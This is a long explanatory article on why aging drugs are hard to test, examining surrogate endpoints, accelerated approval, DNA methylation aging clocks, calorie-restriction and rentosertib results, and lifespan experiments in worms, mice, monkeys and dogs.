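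Ray still thinks that Lp(a) causes heart disease. In the interview with Campbell, Ray suggests that it may make plaques less stable rather than bigger, and that lowering it might help people who start earlier, have higher levels or take the drug for longer. Any of these could be true. Genes act from birth, and a drug started at 65 may come too late to have the same effect. But testing each explanation would require another trial that counts heart attacks and strokes, and this one took seven years.

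Obicetrapib is a more delicate case because it is a CETP inhibitor, like torcetrapib. Three other companies abandoned CETP inhibitors after torcetrapib. Dalcetrapib raised HDL but had no effect on cardiovascular events. Evacetrapib lowered LDL by about 31% in 12,092 patients, but events were just as common as on placebo. Anacetrapib reduced major coronary events by 9% in 30,449 patients over four years, roughly what its modest effect on cholesterol would predict, but Merck decided it wasn't worth selling.

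The European Commission nevertheless approved obicetrapib in September 2026, and Britain followed on November 26. The MHRA's *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia* (2026) reports that the drug lowered LDL by 36% and 33% compared with placebo in two 52-week trials, with the full effect visible by week four. PREVAIL, a trial of more than 9,500 patients, was still testing whether the drug also prevents heart attacks and strokes when Europe approved it, according to Gesund.at's *Neue Therapieoption zur LDL-C-Senkung* (2026). The developer must submit the final PREVAIL results as a condition of the European approval, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), a summary of a company filing.

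Regulators have reasons for treating obicetrapib differently from torcetrapib. Many researchers think torcetrapib did its damage through its effect on aldosterone rather than on CETP, and Gesund.at reports that patients tolerated obicetrapib about as well as placebo. The MHRA does list high blood pressure as a side effect that may affect up to one person in ten. That doesn't show that the drug causes it, since high blood pressure is common in people with high cholesterol, but torcetrapib's history makes the PREVAIL results worth waiting for.

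### Approving first and checking later

Enlicitide won ordinary approval because the FDA regards LDL as an established surrogate. For surrogates with weaker evidence, the agency created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

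Surrogate endpoints worked very well for HIV. Drugs that suppressed the virus and preserved immune cells did keep people alive, and patients who would have died waiting for proof of this got the drugs early.

The record in cancer is more mixed. Julia Beaver and colleagues at the FDA reviewed the 93 accelerated approvals of cancer treatments up to May 2017. Companies had confirmed a benefit for 51 of them (55%) after a median of 3.4 years. Five had left the market, and confirmation was still pending for the other 37.

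In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 to see whether later trials had shown a benefit, meaning that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

| Result after a median of 6.3 years | Approvals out of 46 |
|---|---|
| FDA converted it to regular approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still unresolved | 7 |
| Shown to improve survival or quality of life | 20 |

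The last row overlaps with the others. At least nine of the 29 drugs that the FDA converted to regular approval had therefore not been shown to help patients live longer or better. In many such cases, the confirmatory trial measured another surrogate, usually the time until the tumor grew. That is a sensible thing to measure, but it means that one surrogate was used to confirm another.

Outside cancer, Makena shows how long a mistaken approval can last. The FDA approved this hormone injection in 2011 to prevent premature birth, because fewer women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. That was a surrogate for the real goal, healthier babies. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, the drug didn't improve the babies' health or even reduce premature births. The FDA withdrew the approval in 2023.

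The approval itself had slowed the trial. American women could now get the drug from their doctors and had little reason to risk a placebo, so the investigators recruited most of their participants in Russia and Ukraine. The same would surely happen with a pill that people believed would slow their aging. A regulator who approved it on a surrogate might find hardly anyone willing to spend the next ten years in the control group.

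Such a pill also probably wouldn't qualify for accelerated approval, which is for serious conditions. A healthy 55-year-old doesn't have a serious condition unless the FDA decides that aging is one.

### What it would cost to validate a surrogate for aging

Researchers have to run long trials to validate a surrogate endpoint, but once they have done so, they can use it in shorter trials of many drugs.

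Suppose that a survival trial takes ten years, a surrogate trial takes one, and validating the surrogate takes 15 years because some of the necessary trials start late. For a single drug, the surrogate is a waste of time, with 16 years of work replacing ten. A program with five successive rounds of testing would take 20 years instead of 50. In general, validation pays off if the number of rounds, *n*, is greater than

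*V* / (*w* − *s*),

where *V* is the years of validation, *w* the length of a survival trial and *s* the length of a surrogate trial. Here that is 15/9, so even two rounds are enough to come out ahead. The validation years aren't wasted either, because the trials that supply the points on the graph are also testing drugs that might work.

Surrogate endpoints are a serious reply to Kelly's prediction of many generations of slow experiments, because they save the most time when there are many generations. But a surrogate can't shorten the first 15 years, and those may not have started. Prentice's second condition requires a treatment that changes the true outcome, and nobody has yet found a drug that makes healthy people age more slowly, so there are no data for testing a surrogate this way.

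Researchers might be able to gather some evidence within months by testing any frozen blood left from past trials of statins, hormones and semaglutide. They could check whether an aging clock (an estimate of biological age from molecules in the blood) would have predicted which treatments saved lives. But most of those drugs prevent deaths from one group of diseases, so a clock that predicted their effects might be a good surrogate for heart disease and a poor one for aging.

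A treatment with a new mechanism can reopen the question of whether a surrogate endpoint predicts outcomes. Going from evolocumab to enlicitide is a small change because both block the same protein. Obicetrapib is a larger change, and going from pills that slow aging to partial reprogramming would be larger than either. A biomarker that had correctly predicted the effects of 20 pills might also improve after reprogramming while a few of the treated cells were developing into tumors.

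## Aging clocks and composite health scores

Aging clocks are the leading candidates for a surrogate endpoint for aging. They are statistical models that estimate a person's biological age, risk of death or pace of aging from molecules, usually in the blood. Some researchers are also building broader health scores that add tests of memory, strength and walking.

### How to build a clock

Most clocks use DNA methylation. Cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to their DNA at millions of sites, and with age some sites gain tags while others lose them. For each site, a laboratory can measure the fraction of cells in a blood sample that carry the tag, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Protein clocks use the levels of hundreds or thousands of blood proteins instead.

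The builder chooses a target, such as age in years, and a computer finds a weight *b* for each site's measurement *x*:

prediction = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Ordinary regression picks the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. It fails here because there are usually far more sites than people. The computer can then fit the original data perfectly, noise included, and do badly on anyone new. Penalized regression discourages this by adding a cost for large weights. In a common version called the elastic net, the computer minimizes

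sum of squared errors + λ × (½ × sum of |*b*| + ¼ × sum of *b*²).

The |*b*| term sets most weights to exactly zero. The *b*² term spreads weight across sites that change together, so the prediction doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. A larger λ gives a simpler clock. Builders usually choose the λ that gives the best predictions for people they left out of the calculation.

Horvath (2013), in *DNA methylation age of human tissues and cell types*, assembled nearly 8,000 samples from 51 healthy tissues and cell types to build and test a clock that predicts age from DNA methylation. Elastic net regression selected 353 of the 21,369 methylation sites considered. In samples not used to build the clock, half of the predictions were within 3.6 years of the person's real age.

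### Calendar age, death and decline as targets

A clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would be useless in a drug trial, because it would give the same reading to a marathon runner and a heavy smoker who were both 60. A clock is medically useful only when its estimate differs from calendar age, and some of those differences are just noise. Horvath also tested blood cells from people with progeria, a group of diseases that resemble very fast aging, and found that the cells did not look older by the clock than those of healthy people.

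GrimAge predicts a more relevant target, the time until death. Lu, Quach and colleagues built it in two stages using data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American health survey (*DNA methylation GrimAge strongly predicts lifespan and healthspan*, 2019). They first used methylation to estimate smoking history and the levels of 88 blood proteins, and kept the 12 proteins they could estimate reasonably well. They then combined those estimates with age and sex to predict when people had died. The final version uses smoking, seven proteins and 1,030 methylation sites.

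GrimAge's output is a risk of death, which its developers converted to years by rescaling it to match the average and spread of the Framingham volunteers' ages. In the part of the survey they had kept for testing, each extra GrimAge year was associated with 12% higher mortality, close to the 9% that the Gompertz law gives for a calendar year. GrimAge is therefore good at identifying people likely to die early. But it is based on differences between people, many of whom differed in how much they had smoked, and we can't infer from those differences what happens when a drug changes the reading.

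DunedinPACE estimates how fast a person is aging instead of their age. In *DunedinPACE, a DNA methylation biomarker of the pace of aging* (2022), Belsky, Caspi and colleagues used data from a study of 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Researchers had measured 19 signs of health, including the condition of the heart, kidneys, lungs and gums, when the participants were 26, 32, 38 and 45. The team combined each person's rates of change into one number, with 1 as the average. The slowest person had aged 0.4 years per calendar year, and the fastest 2.4. The team then used an elastic net to select 173 methylation sites that could estimate this number from one blood sample taken at 45.

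Because all the participants were the same age, the method avoids mistaking differences between generations for aging. However, the data it was trained to predict include no deaths and no one over 45, and they describe aging over the previous two decades. A drug that lowers someone's DunedinPACE after a year can't have changed how that person aged before taking it, so researchers have to assume that the same 173 sites also track the current speed of aging.

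### Two years of calorie restriction

CALERIE, an American trial, provides some of the best randomized evidence on how lifestyle changes affect aging clocks. Its investigators assigned 145 healthy adults, with an average age of 38, to eat 25% fewer calories for two years, and 75 to eat as usual. The dieters actually cut their calories by about 12%. Waziry, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging*, later analyzed blood from 197 of the 220 participants.

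DunedinPACE was 2% to 3% slower in the dieters than in the control group. GrimAge and PhenoAge, two clocks linked to mortality, showed no effect. Other analyses of the same trial produced different results. *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans* describes an age score calculated from ordinary clinical measurements, and *Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans* examines groups of methylation sites that earlier studies had linked to age.

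| Measure | Dieters compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Age score from clinical measurements | Rose 0.11 years per year, against 0.71 |
| DunedinPACE | 2% to 3% slower |
| GrimAge and PhenoAge | No significant difference |
| Methylation sites linked to calendar age | Shifted toward older age |

This table could be used to support the claim that calorie restriction slows aging a lot, a little or not at all. The large effect on the clinical score is unsurprising, since measures like cholesterol and blood pressure improve quickly when people eat less. Those improvements are good for people, but they may not mean that the rest of the body is aging more slowly.

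Waziry and colleagues suggest that the change in DunedinPACE could correspond to as much as 10% to 15% lower mortality. They base this on observational studies, in which people with different readings probably differ in many other ways too. If DunedinPACE literally measures the pace of aging, aging 2.5% more slowly for two years would leave someone about 18 days younger and cut mortality by 0.4%. Even 40 years at that pace would make a person only one year younger and cut mortality by about 8%.

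The published follow-up ended with the diet, so nobody knows whether the dieters will live longer. Following them for longer would help show whether the diet affects disease, but for decades there would be too few deaths to learn much about survival. A group of 220 Americans their age would have roughly one death every two years.

### Rentosertib and the six protein clocks

The most publicized clock result of 2026 came from rentosertib, Insilico's drug for lung fibrosis. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* (2026), 42 of the 71 patients in the phase 2 trial agreed to have their blood proteins analyzed. The researchers measured 2,841 proteins before treatment and after two, four and 12 weeks, then entered the measurements into the six clocks. All six gave younger readings with the drug.

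The effect was largest at week four, when the clocks that estimate calendar age read 2.7 to 3.5 years younger in one group. The Next Web reports that this group took 30 milligrams twice a day, while Öz says it took 60 milligrams once a day. The discrepancy matters because lung function improved most in the once-daily group. If the clocks changed most in the twice-daily group, that would hint that they were detecting something besides better lungs. The evidence would be weak, because the 42 participants were divided among a placebo and three doses, with around ten in each group.

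The chemist Michael Levitt told The Next Web that the agreement between the clocks convinced him more than the size of the effect, because different groups had built them from different data. That makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one model. But all six clocks used blood from the same patients, so their agreement doesn't show what caused the change they measured.

An obvious alternative explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the drug treated the lungs without slowing aging anywhere else. Lung fibrosis involves inflammation and tissue damage, which alter proteins in the blood, so treating it could make the blood look younger. Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and colleagues (2025) had argued for testing such drugs in lung fibrosis in *Age-related diseases as a testbed for anti-aging therapeutics*. But AJMC (2025) reported on a computer analysis that found the disease had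 a different molecular signature from ordinary aging, so results in these patients may not carry over to healthy people.

A fairly inexpensive check would be to run the same clocks on patients taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the older drugs that slow lung fibrosis. If their blood also looked younger, the effect on the lungs would probably explain the rentosertib result. A trial of rentosertib in people without lung disease would be a better test, but it would raise the question of safety. The Next Web reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity, which the clocks did not reveal, and that four of the seven were also taking nintedanib.

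The timing also fits the treatment of a disease better than slower aging. Even a drug that slowed aging by 20% would take 15 years to make patients biologically three years younger than the control group. Öz reports that the gap in this trial appeared within four weeks and then stopped growing, even though many individual proteins kept changing. Real rejuvenation could in theory also be fast, but relieving inflammation works quickly too.

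### If "three years younger" were real

Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, spoke to The Next Web about the benefits "if you manage to add 3 years to everyone's life". A three-year drop on an aging clock would add less than three years. By American life tables, giving a 70-year-old the mortality of a 67-year-old adds only about two years of life. That gain would still be extraordinary for a pill, and a survival trial could test for it.

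With mortality doubling every eight years, being three years younger gives a hazard ratio of 2^(−3/8), or 0.77. By Schoenfeld's formula, investigators would need about 465 deaths to confirm that 23% reduction in the death rate. If mortality doubles every 7.7 years, the reduction is 24% and they would need about 430 deaths. Among 70-year-olds with a 2% yearly risk of death, observing either number of deaths would take roughly 25,000 person-years, or 5,000 people followed for five years. The 42 patients in the clock analysis contributed fewer than ten person-years.

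That calculation assumes the benefit appears at once and lasts as long as people take the drug. Nobody has measured the clocks beyond week 12.

### Semaglutide, omega-3 and a supplement

Semaglutide offers a better test of whether clocks predict survival, because SELECT had already shown 19% fewer deaths among heart patients who took it. In 2025 Michael Corley and colleagues reported on a 32-week placebo-controlled trial in people with HIV who had excess abdominal fat. One version of GrimAge read 3.1 years younger with semaglutide than with placebo. By the Gompertz law, that difference predicts about 24% fewer deaths, close to the 19% in SELECT.

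This match is less impressive when the other clocks are considered. The original GrimAge read only 1.4 years younger and PhenoAge 4.9 years younger, so the predicted fall in mortality could range from 11% to 35%, depending on the clock. The two trials also enrolled very different people. A better test would apply one clock, chosen in advance, to any blood samples left from SELECT.

Omega-3 had a much smaller effect. In *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise* (2025), Heike Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues studied 777 people aged 70 or over from the European trial DO-HEALTH. Taking a gram of omega-3 a day for three years slowed three clocks, typically by three or four months. But DO-HEALTH's main results, published in 2020, showed that none of the three treatments significantly improved the trial's chosen health outcomes, which included blood pressure, memory, fractures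 and infections.

Both results could be right, because a three-month difference in aging would lower mortality by less than 3%, and a trial would need around 45,000 deaths to confirm that. Clocks can therefore detect effects that survival trials are unlikely ever to check, which makes them attractive but also makes a false result hard to expose.

To make such trials comparable, Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026), in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, calculated the same 16 clocks for 51 intervention studies. Nineteen treatments lowered the readings overall, five raised them and 26 had no significant effect. DunedinPACE was the most responsive clock, falling in 16 studies and rising in one. Drugs that block the inflammatory protein TNF produced some of the most consistent improvements, in patients with arthritis or bowel disease. Like rentosertib,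 these drugs treat a disease that itself affects the blood.

Most of these comparisons are of the same people before and after treatment, so they don't rule out changes that would have happened anyway. Some of the researchers work for TruDiagnostic, which sells clock tests. *Turning back time*, a review from May 2026, lists other treatments that have apparently slowed the newer clocks, including a statin, multivitamins, ketamine infusions and plasma from umbilical cords. These treatments probably don't all slow aging.

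A study of the supplement Rejuvant shows how misleading aging-clock results can be. Demidenko, Barardo and colleagues (2021), in *Rejuvant®, a potential life-extending compound formulation with alpha-ketoglutarate and vitamins*, reported that 42 users became eight years biologically younger after an average of seven months. Taken at face value, that result would mean the supplement had halved their risk of death. But the study had no placebo group, and its test, which used only nine methylation sites in saliva, typically missed a person's real age by about four years. Employees of the company that sold the supplement and of the company that made the test co-wrote the study.

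### Noise and disagreement

*When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports that older clocks can give results 0.9 to 2.4 years apart when a laboratory tests the same person twice. Someone who tests two years younger after a month of supplements may therefore not have changed. Newer versions combine information from many DNA sites that vary together, which cuts the difference to 0.3 to 0.8 years. A trial can also average out random noise by enrolling more people.

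Choosing among clocks is a harder problem to fix. If researchers try 12 independent clocks on a useless treatment, the chance that at least one shows a significant effect at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Real clocks overlap, so the true figure is lower, but researchers could still often find a false positive to report. Borrus and colleagues calculated 11 more clocks for each of three treatments that had appeared to lower one clock, and none significantly confirmed the original finding.

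They then looked at three events that ought to make people biologically older: major surgery, cancer treatment and COVID-19. DunedinPACE and the less noisy versions of GrimAge and PhenoAge rose after all three. The older clocks that predict calendar age mostly showed no such rise, and one of them gave significantly younger ages after radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The researchers conclude that a change is more believable when it appears in reliable clocks, in clocks built to predict mortality or the pace of aging, and in the same direction across several clocks.

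These rules are sensible, and the rentosertib result would meet the last one fairly well. But the surgery data show the rules' limits. Researchers took the second blood sample only a day after the first, which is too soon for anyone to have aged by years. Several good clocks can agree because they all respond to stress or inflammation, which may pass within weeks.

Different clocks also rank people differently by how fast they are aging. *There Are Multiple Clocks That Time Us* followed 14 indicators of age for seven years. Horvath's and Hannum's methylation clocks both estimate calendar age, but changes in the two had a correlation of only 0.30. Changes in methylation were almost unrelated to changes in other kinds of indicator, such as how long people expected to live. Some of this variation is noise, but organs may also age at different speeds, in which case no single number can describe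 the whole body.

### Does a change in the clock predict survival?

Most of the evidence for aging clocks shows that people whose clock age is high for their actual age tend to die sooner. A drug trial relies instead on how a person's clock age changes over time. Kuo, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort*, examined whether such changes were linked to survival in 699 Italians who had given two or three blood samples between 1998 and 2013. Researchers followed them for up to 24 years, during which 396 died.

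A faster rise in a clock's reading, considered alone, predicted death for only two of the seven clocks, PhenoAge and Hannum's. People's first GrimAge reading was one of the best predictors, with mortality 38% higher for each additional standard deviation, but the speed at which GrimAge rose afterward hardly predicted death at all. When the researchers considered the first reading and the rise together, faster rises predicted death for most clocks.

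Chance may explain much of the difference. Someone whose first reading is too high because of noise will probably have a lower second reading and so appear to age slowly. This hides part of the real relationship until researchers adjust for the first reading. The combined result is fairer, and it supports the clocks.

Even if a clock predicts death, that doesn't show that lowering its reading with a drug makes people live longer. Heart failure, for example, may both worsen a person's readings and kill them. *Physiological health Age (PhysAge)* cites a genetic analysis that looked for methylation sites that help cause aging and found no existing clock especially rich in them. If methylation changes are mostly a by-product of aging, reversing them may not extend life.

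Partial reprogramming, which works by rewriting methylation, is likely to produce a younger reading on a methylation clock whether or not the patient benefits. Horvath found that turning adult cells back into stem cells resets his clock to about zero. For a treatment like ER-100, a clock would be useful for checking that the genes had switched on, but weak evidence of a longer life.

### PROSPR and the intrinsic-capacity score

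The largest attempt to get past these problems is an American program called PROSPR. In February 2026 ARPA-H announced contracts worth up to $144 million over five years for seven research teams. The program aims to find early signs of long-term health that respond to treatment, and to use them in trials lasting one to three years. Andrew Brack, who runs the program, told Leslie that it would "build the train tracks" for large trials of aging drugs.

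A team led by Stanford University is to build the main score. It will measure intrinsic capacity, the World Health Organization's term for a person's combined physical and mental abilities. Buck Institute's *THRIVE* (2026) says the score will combine questionnaires, physical tests, blood measurements and data from Whoop wristbands. It should predict death, hospital stays, multiple diseases and loss of abilities up to 20 years ahead. The team has an award of up to $34.5 million and wants to sell a home testing kit for under $100.

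The team doesn't have to wait 20 years to start, because it can use old studies whose participants have already aged. That works less well for the wristbands, because Whoop was founded in 2012 and nobody has two decades of its data. The researchers will have to connect the new measurements to the old ones indirectly.

Intrinsic capacity, unlike a methylation clock, reflects abilities people care about, such as climbing stairs and remembering names. A drug that preserved those abilities would be worth taking even if it didn't lengthen life. But some drugs can improve performance without affecting aging. A painkiller might help someone with bad knees walk faster, and treating depression might improve several parts of the score at once.

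A team at the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio will run VITAL-H, a phase 3 trial of three approved drugs: the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, semaglutide, and rapamycin, which suppresses the immune system and lengthens life in mice. Leslie reports that the investigators will enroll healthy people in their 60s and measure their physical and mental decline. Other teams will test new compounds, and a team led by Columbia University will search past trials for measurements that responded to treatment.

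A hypothetical example shows how a good score could save time and money. Suppose a drug slows aging by 20% in 70-year-olds, so that after three years they are 0.6 years younger than the control group. Suppose also that scores among people of the same age have a standard deviation equal to eight years of aging. By the usual formula for comparing averages, a trial would need about 2,800 people per group. If starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the starting scores would reduce this to about 1,000.

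A three-year trial of the same drug that counted deaths would need around 650,000 people in total. Using the score instead reduces the number of people needed far more than any other shortcut for testing a slow-acting drug, but this approach depends entirely on the score measuring what it is supposed to.

### What would validate a score

Good aging clocks already pass the easiest test, which is predicting death in people whose data weren't used to build them. A score for drug trials must also give repeatable results, and changes in the score must predict later health. Researchers can check all of this in existing studies within a few years.

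Short trials can then help distinguish slower aging from a direct effect of the drug. If aging has slowed, the gap in scores should keep widening while people take the drug and stay roughly the same after they stop, because the treated group has accumulated less damage. If the drug was only masking symptoms or calming inflammation, the gap should appear early, level off and mostly vanish after treatment ends. CALERIE and the rentosertib trial reported no clock readings after treatment stopped, and adding a few months of follow-up readings would cost little.

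None of this meets Prentice's criteria, so researchers would still need survival trials of several different kinds of drug, ideally including some that failed or did harm. A score that improved with every drug, even the dangerous ones, would be worthless. ARPA-H has already started on the regulatory side. Its *PROSPR* page describes an expert document for the FDA with a stepwise plan for validating intrinsic capacity as an endpoint.

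Following participants after the short trials end would supply some of the missing evidence. In a trial of 2,000 people aged 65 with average mortality, it would take about 11 years to reach the 430 deaths needed to confirm a 24% reduction in the death rate, and longer if the volunteers were unusually healthy. The investigators would also have to keep the control group off the drugs throughout.

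## Lifespan experiments in short-lived animals

Researchers can get lifespan results sooner by testing a treatment in animals that age faster than people. A laboratory mouse lives about 30 months, so a scientist can follow a generation from weaning to death within the term of one research grant. But the animals with the shortest lives also tend to be the least like people.

### From worms to monkeys

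The table gives rough figures for experiments that start with young animals and continue until nearly all of them have died. The last column shows how many such experiments a scientist could finish one after another in 30 years.

| Animal | Typical lifespan | Length of one experiment | Experiments in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2 to 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 260 |
| Killifish | 4 to 6 months | 10 months | 36 |
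| Mouse | 30 months | 3 to 4 years | 8 |
| Dog | 10 to 13 years | 16 years | 1 |
| Rhesus monkey | 25 years | 35 years | 0 |

If a research program needed ten successive rounds, it would take a little over a year in worms and 350 years in monkeys.

Worms are the best animals for testing large numbers of genes or treatments. In the early 2000s, two laboratories fed the roundworm *C. elegans* bacteria that silenced its genes one at a time, and looked for worms that lived longer. Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026) write in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* that this work identified dozens of genes over the next decade, and that many genes that control aging in worms and flies play a similar role in mice. They also describe a proposal to use robots to test a million treatments in worms within a few years for less than $5 million.

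A worm has no heart or blood vessels, and in an adult only the cells that make eggs and sperm still divide. A worm experiment therefore can't show whether a drug prevents heart attacks or causes cancer. Austad and colleagues write that there isn't enough data even to estimate how often a drug that works in worms will work in mice.

The turquoise killifish lives in African ponds that dry up every year, so it has evolved to grow up and die within months, but it is a vertebrate with a brain, a heart and an immune system. In 2006 Dario Valenzano and colleagues reported that resveratrol, a compound found in red wine, lengthened the median life of killifish by more than half. Other laboratories had already reported gains in yeast, worms and flies. American researchers later fed resveratrol to normal mice, which lived no longer than usual.

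### The Interventions Testing Program

The Interventions Testing Program (ITP), funded by the US National Institute on Aging, tested resveratrol in mice. Three laboratories test each treatment independently in both sexes, and the program publishes every result, including failures. The mice are genetically diverse because a drug that helps one inbred strain may only be correcting a weakness specific to that strain.

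The ITP uses enough mice to have 80% power to detect a 10% change in lifespan, even if one laboratory produces no data. Mouse mortality doubles roughly every three or four months, so a 10% increase in lifespan, about three months, corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.55. By Schoenfeld's formula, detecting that takes only about 90 deaths, and therefore about 90 mice, since all of them are followed until they die. In people, 10% of an 80-year life is eight years, which is one doubling of mortality under the Gompertz law and corresponds to a hazard ratio of 0.5. A much smaller effect would be very welcome in people, but the ITP would probably miss it.

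The program's best-known success is rapamycin. The mice were already 20 months old when treatment began, because the researchers had needed so long to make a form of the drug that would stay stable in mouse food. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported that the age by which 90% of the mice had died still rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. In later tests, rapamycin lengthened median lifespan by as much as 26% in females and 23% in males, more than any other single drug the program has tried.

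The late start proved useful because a drug that works from middle age is more practical for people, and researchers can test it in about two years if they buy old mice.

Fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened life in ITP mice, but nine did so only in males. Canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, lengthened the lives of males and shortened those of females when treatment began at 16 months. Old females had about three times as much of the drug in their blood as old males, which may explain the difference.

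Experts nominate the treatments that the ITP tests, but only about 15% work at the first dose tried. The program has also failed to reproduce other laboratories' good results for metformin and alpha-ketoglutarate. Alpha-ketoglutarate is the main ingredient of Rejuvant, the supplement whose users supposedly became eight years younger. In *Astaxanthin, meclizine, mitoglitazone, pioglitazone, alpha-ketoglutarate, mifepristone, methotrexate, and atorvastatin-telmisartan*, Korstanje, Strong and colleagues list alpha-ketoglutarate among eight treatments that did not lengthen the lives of the ITP's mice.

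### Thirty years of hungry monkeys

Calorie restriction lengthens the lives of mice and rats more reliably than any drug. To find out whether it works in primates, the National Institute on Aging began feeding rhesus monkeys about 30% less than usual in 1987, and the University of Wisconsin started a similar study two years later. The work continued until 2017.

Monkeys on the restricted diet lived significantly longer than their control group in the Wisconsin study, but not in the National Institute on Aging study. Both studies found some improvements in health.

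The control groups most likely explain the different results. Wisconsin let its control monkeys eat as much as they liked of a fairly sugary diet, and they grew heavier than the control monkeys at the National Institute on Aging, which got measured portions. The Wisconsin study may therefore have shown mainly that overeating shortens life. The National Institute on Aging also started calorie restriction in its monkeys at widely varying ages. Austad and colleagues conclude that the two studies did not settle whether calorie restriction slows aging in primates.

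Both colonies were too small to detect anything but a huge effect. The Wisconsin colony had 76 monkeys, and detecting even a halving of the death rate takes 65 deaths, so the investigators would have had to wait until most of the colony was dead. Detecting a 20% reduction would take 630 deaths, more than three times the number of monkeys in both studies combined.

The monkey research is a very good example of the slow experiments Kelly describes. After three decades, investigators who wanted to correct the control diet would have to start again with young monkeys. But one much larger study with both control diets would have given a clearer answer in the same 30 years, if someone had funded it.

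### Old dogs

Pet dogs live in their owners' homes, breathe the same air and get many of the same diseases of old age. Researchers can also recruit dogs that are already old, which avoids most of the 16-year wait.

The Dog Aging Project, an American research group, is giving rapamycin or a placebo to middle-aged and older dogs in a trial called TRIAD. The main outcome is lifespan, and the investigators want 80% power to detect a 9% change. They originally aimed for 580 dogs. They had screened 252 and enrolled 158, according to a 2025 paper cited in *Why canine healthspan matters more than lifespan* (Nagy, 2026).

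The San Francisco company Loyal is further along with LOY-002, a pill meant to correct age-related changes in metabolism in dogs aged ten or over. Loyal is seeking conditional approval from the FDA, which also regulates animal drugs. To get it, a company must show that its drug is safe, that it can manufacture the drug properly and that there is a "reasonable expectation" that the drug works. It can then sell the drug for up to five years while it collects full proof. This is much like accelerated approval for human drugs, but here the FDA has accepted a longer life as a legitimate goal.

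The FDA accepted the effectiveness section for LOY-002 in February 2025, and Loyal (2026) announced in January that the FDA had accepted the safety section too. According to Sidewalk Dog, a website for dog owners, only the manufacturing section is left. Loyal had hoped to finish it by the end of 2025. The drug apparently still lacked approval in mid-November 2026, when Argenta and Loyal announced a partnership on another of Loyal's drugs, LOY-003 (*Argenta und Loyal geben Partnerschaft zur Weiterentwicklung von LOY-003 bekannt*, 2026).

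The main test of LOY-002 is STAY, a placebo-controlled trial that treated its first dog in December 2023 and should last about four years. Veterinary Practice News reported in February 2026 that all 1,300 dogs had been enrolled. If the trial ends in late 2027, average follow-up will be about three years. If 15% of dogs their age die each year, about 500 will die in that time, enough to detect a drop of a little over 20% in the death rate. In a trial of 1,300 people aged 70, only about 80 would die in three years.

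Dogs share our homes and our diseases, and they can provide a survival result within a few years. But the approval process has been no quicker. Loyal spent more than four years on the effectiveness section alone for LOY-001, an injection for large dogs, partly because no company had ever asked the FDA to approve a drug for extending life.

### RMR1: four treatments in 1,000 mice

The most ambitious mouse experiments come from Aubrey de Grey's LEV Foundation. Its goal, robust mouse rejuvenation, is to at least double the remaining lifespan of ordinary mice treated from middle age. The foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* specifies that the mice must come from a strain that normally lives at least 30 months, treatment must begin at 18 months of age or later, and both average and maximum lifespan must rise by at least 12 months.

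De Grey sees aging as the accumulation of several kinds of damage. If a treatment repairs one kind, the others will still kill the animal more or less on schedule, so he expects large gains only from treatments in combination. RMR1, the foundation's first study, combined four:

- rapamycin, mixed into the food
- a drug meant to kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and often cause inflammation
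- a gene therapy for telomerase, delivered through the nose
- blood-forming stem cells from young donors

The foundation started treating 500 male and 500 female mice when they were about 19 months old. In each sex, one group got all four treatments and another got none. Four groups each got a single treatment, and four got every treatment but one. If two treatments interfered with each other, the mice that went without one of them should have done better than those that got all four.

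The last mouse died on February 12, 2025. Mice of both sexes that received all four treatments outlived untreated mice by about four months on average, only a third of the target. The oldest mice lived little longer than usual. In *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, a talk in Dublin, De Grey (2025) said the team had hoped to beat the roughly four months that rapamycin alone or a restricted diet adds when started at the same age, but had not done so.

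In females, rapamycin accounted for nearly all of the increase in lifespan. Those that got only rapamycin lived almost as long as those that got all four treatments. Females that got the other three treatments without rapamycin survived as well as the best groups for about a year, but then died off quickly until their survival rate was no higher than the control group's. The foundation thinks the repairs worked but the damage came back because the mice had been treated only once.

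In males, the full combination did better than rapamycin alone for most of the study, which is the best evidence that the other treatments helped. But two other male groups did much worse than the control group for a year and then caught up, and de Grey said he had no real explanation.

The foundation calls the treatments' effects additive. They may be, but if the full combination extended life about as much as rapamycin usually does alone, the other three treatments can't have added much. The groups were also small, at 50 mice each, so a comparison of two groups can reliably detect only a difference in death rate of at least about 40%, equivalent to about three months of mouse aging. Each treatment went to five of the ten groups, so pooling the groups gives a much better test of whether a treatment helps on average. But pooling is a poor way to find out which combinations work best, which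 was the purpose of the study.

One of the treatments, a drug against senescent cells, may hardly have been tested. The liquid needed to inject it proved unstable and toxic in pilot tests, so the researchers gave the drug by mouth, and it probably broke down in the gut. The mice showed no sign of the drug's usual side effect on blood platelets. Analyzing stored tissue might show whether it killed any senescent cells, but the foundation says it lacks the $50,000 to $100,000 needed to begin.

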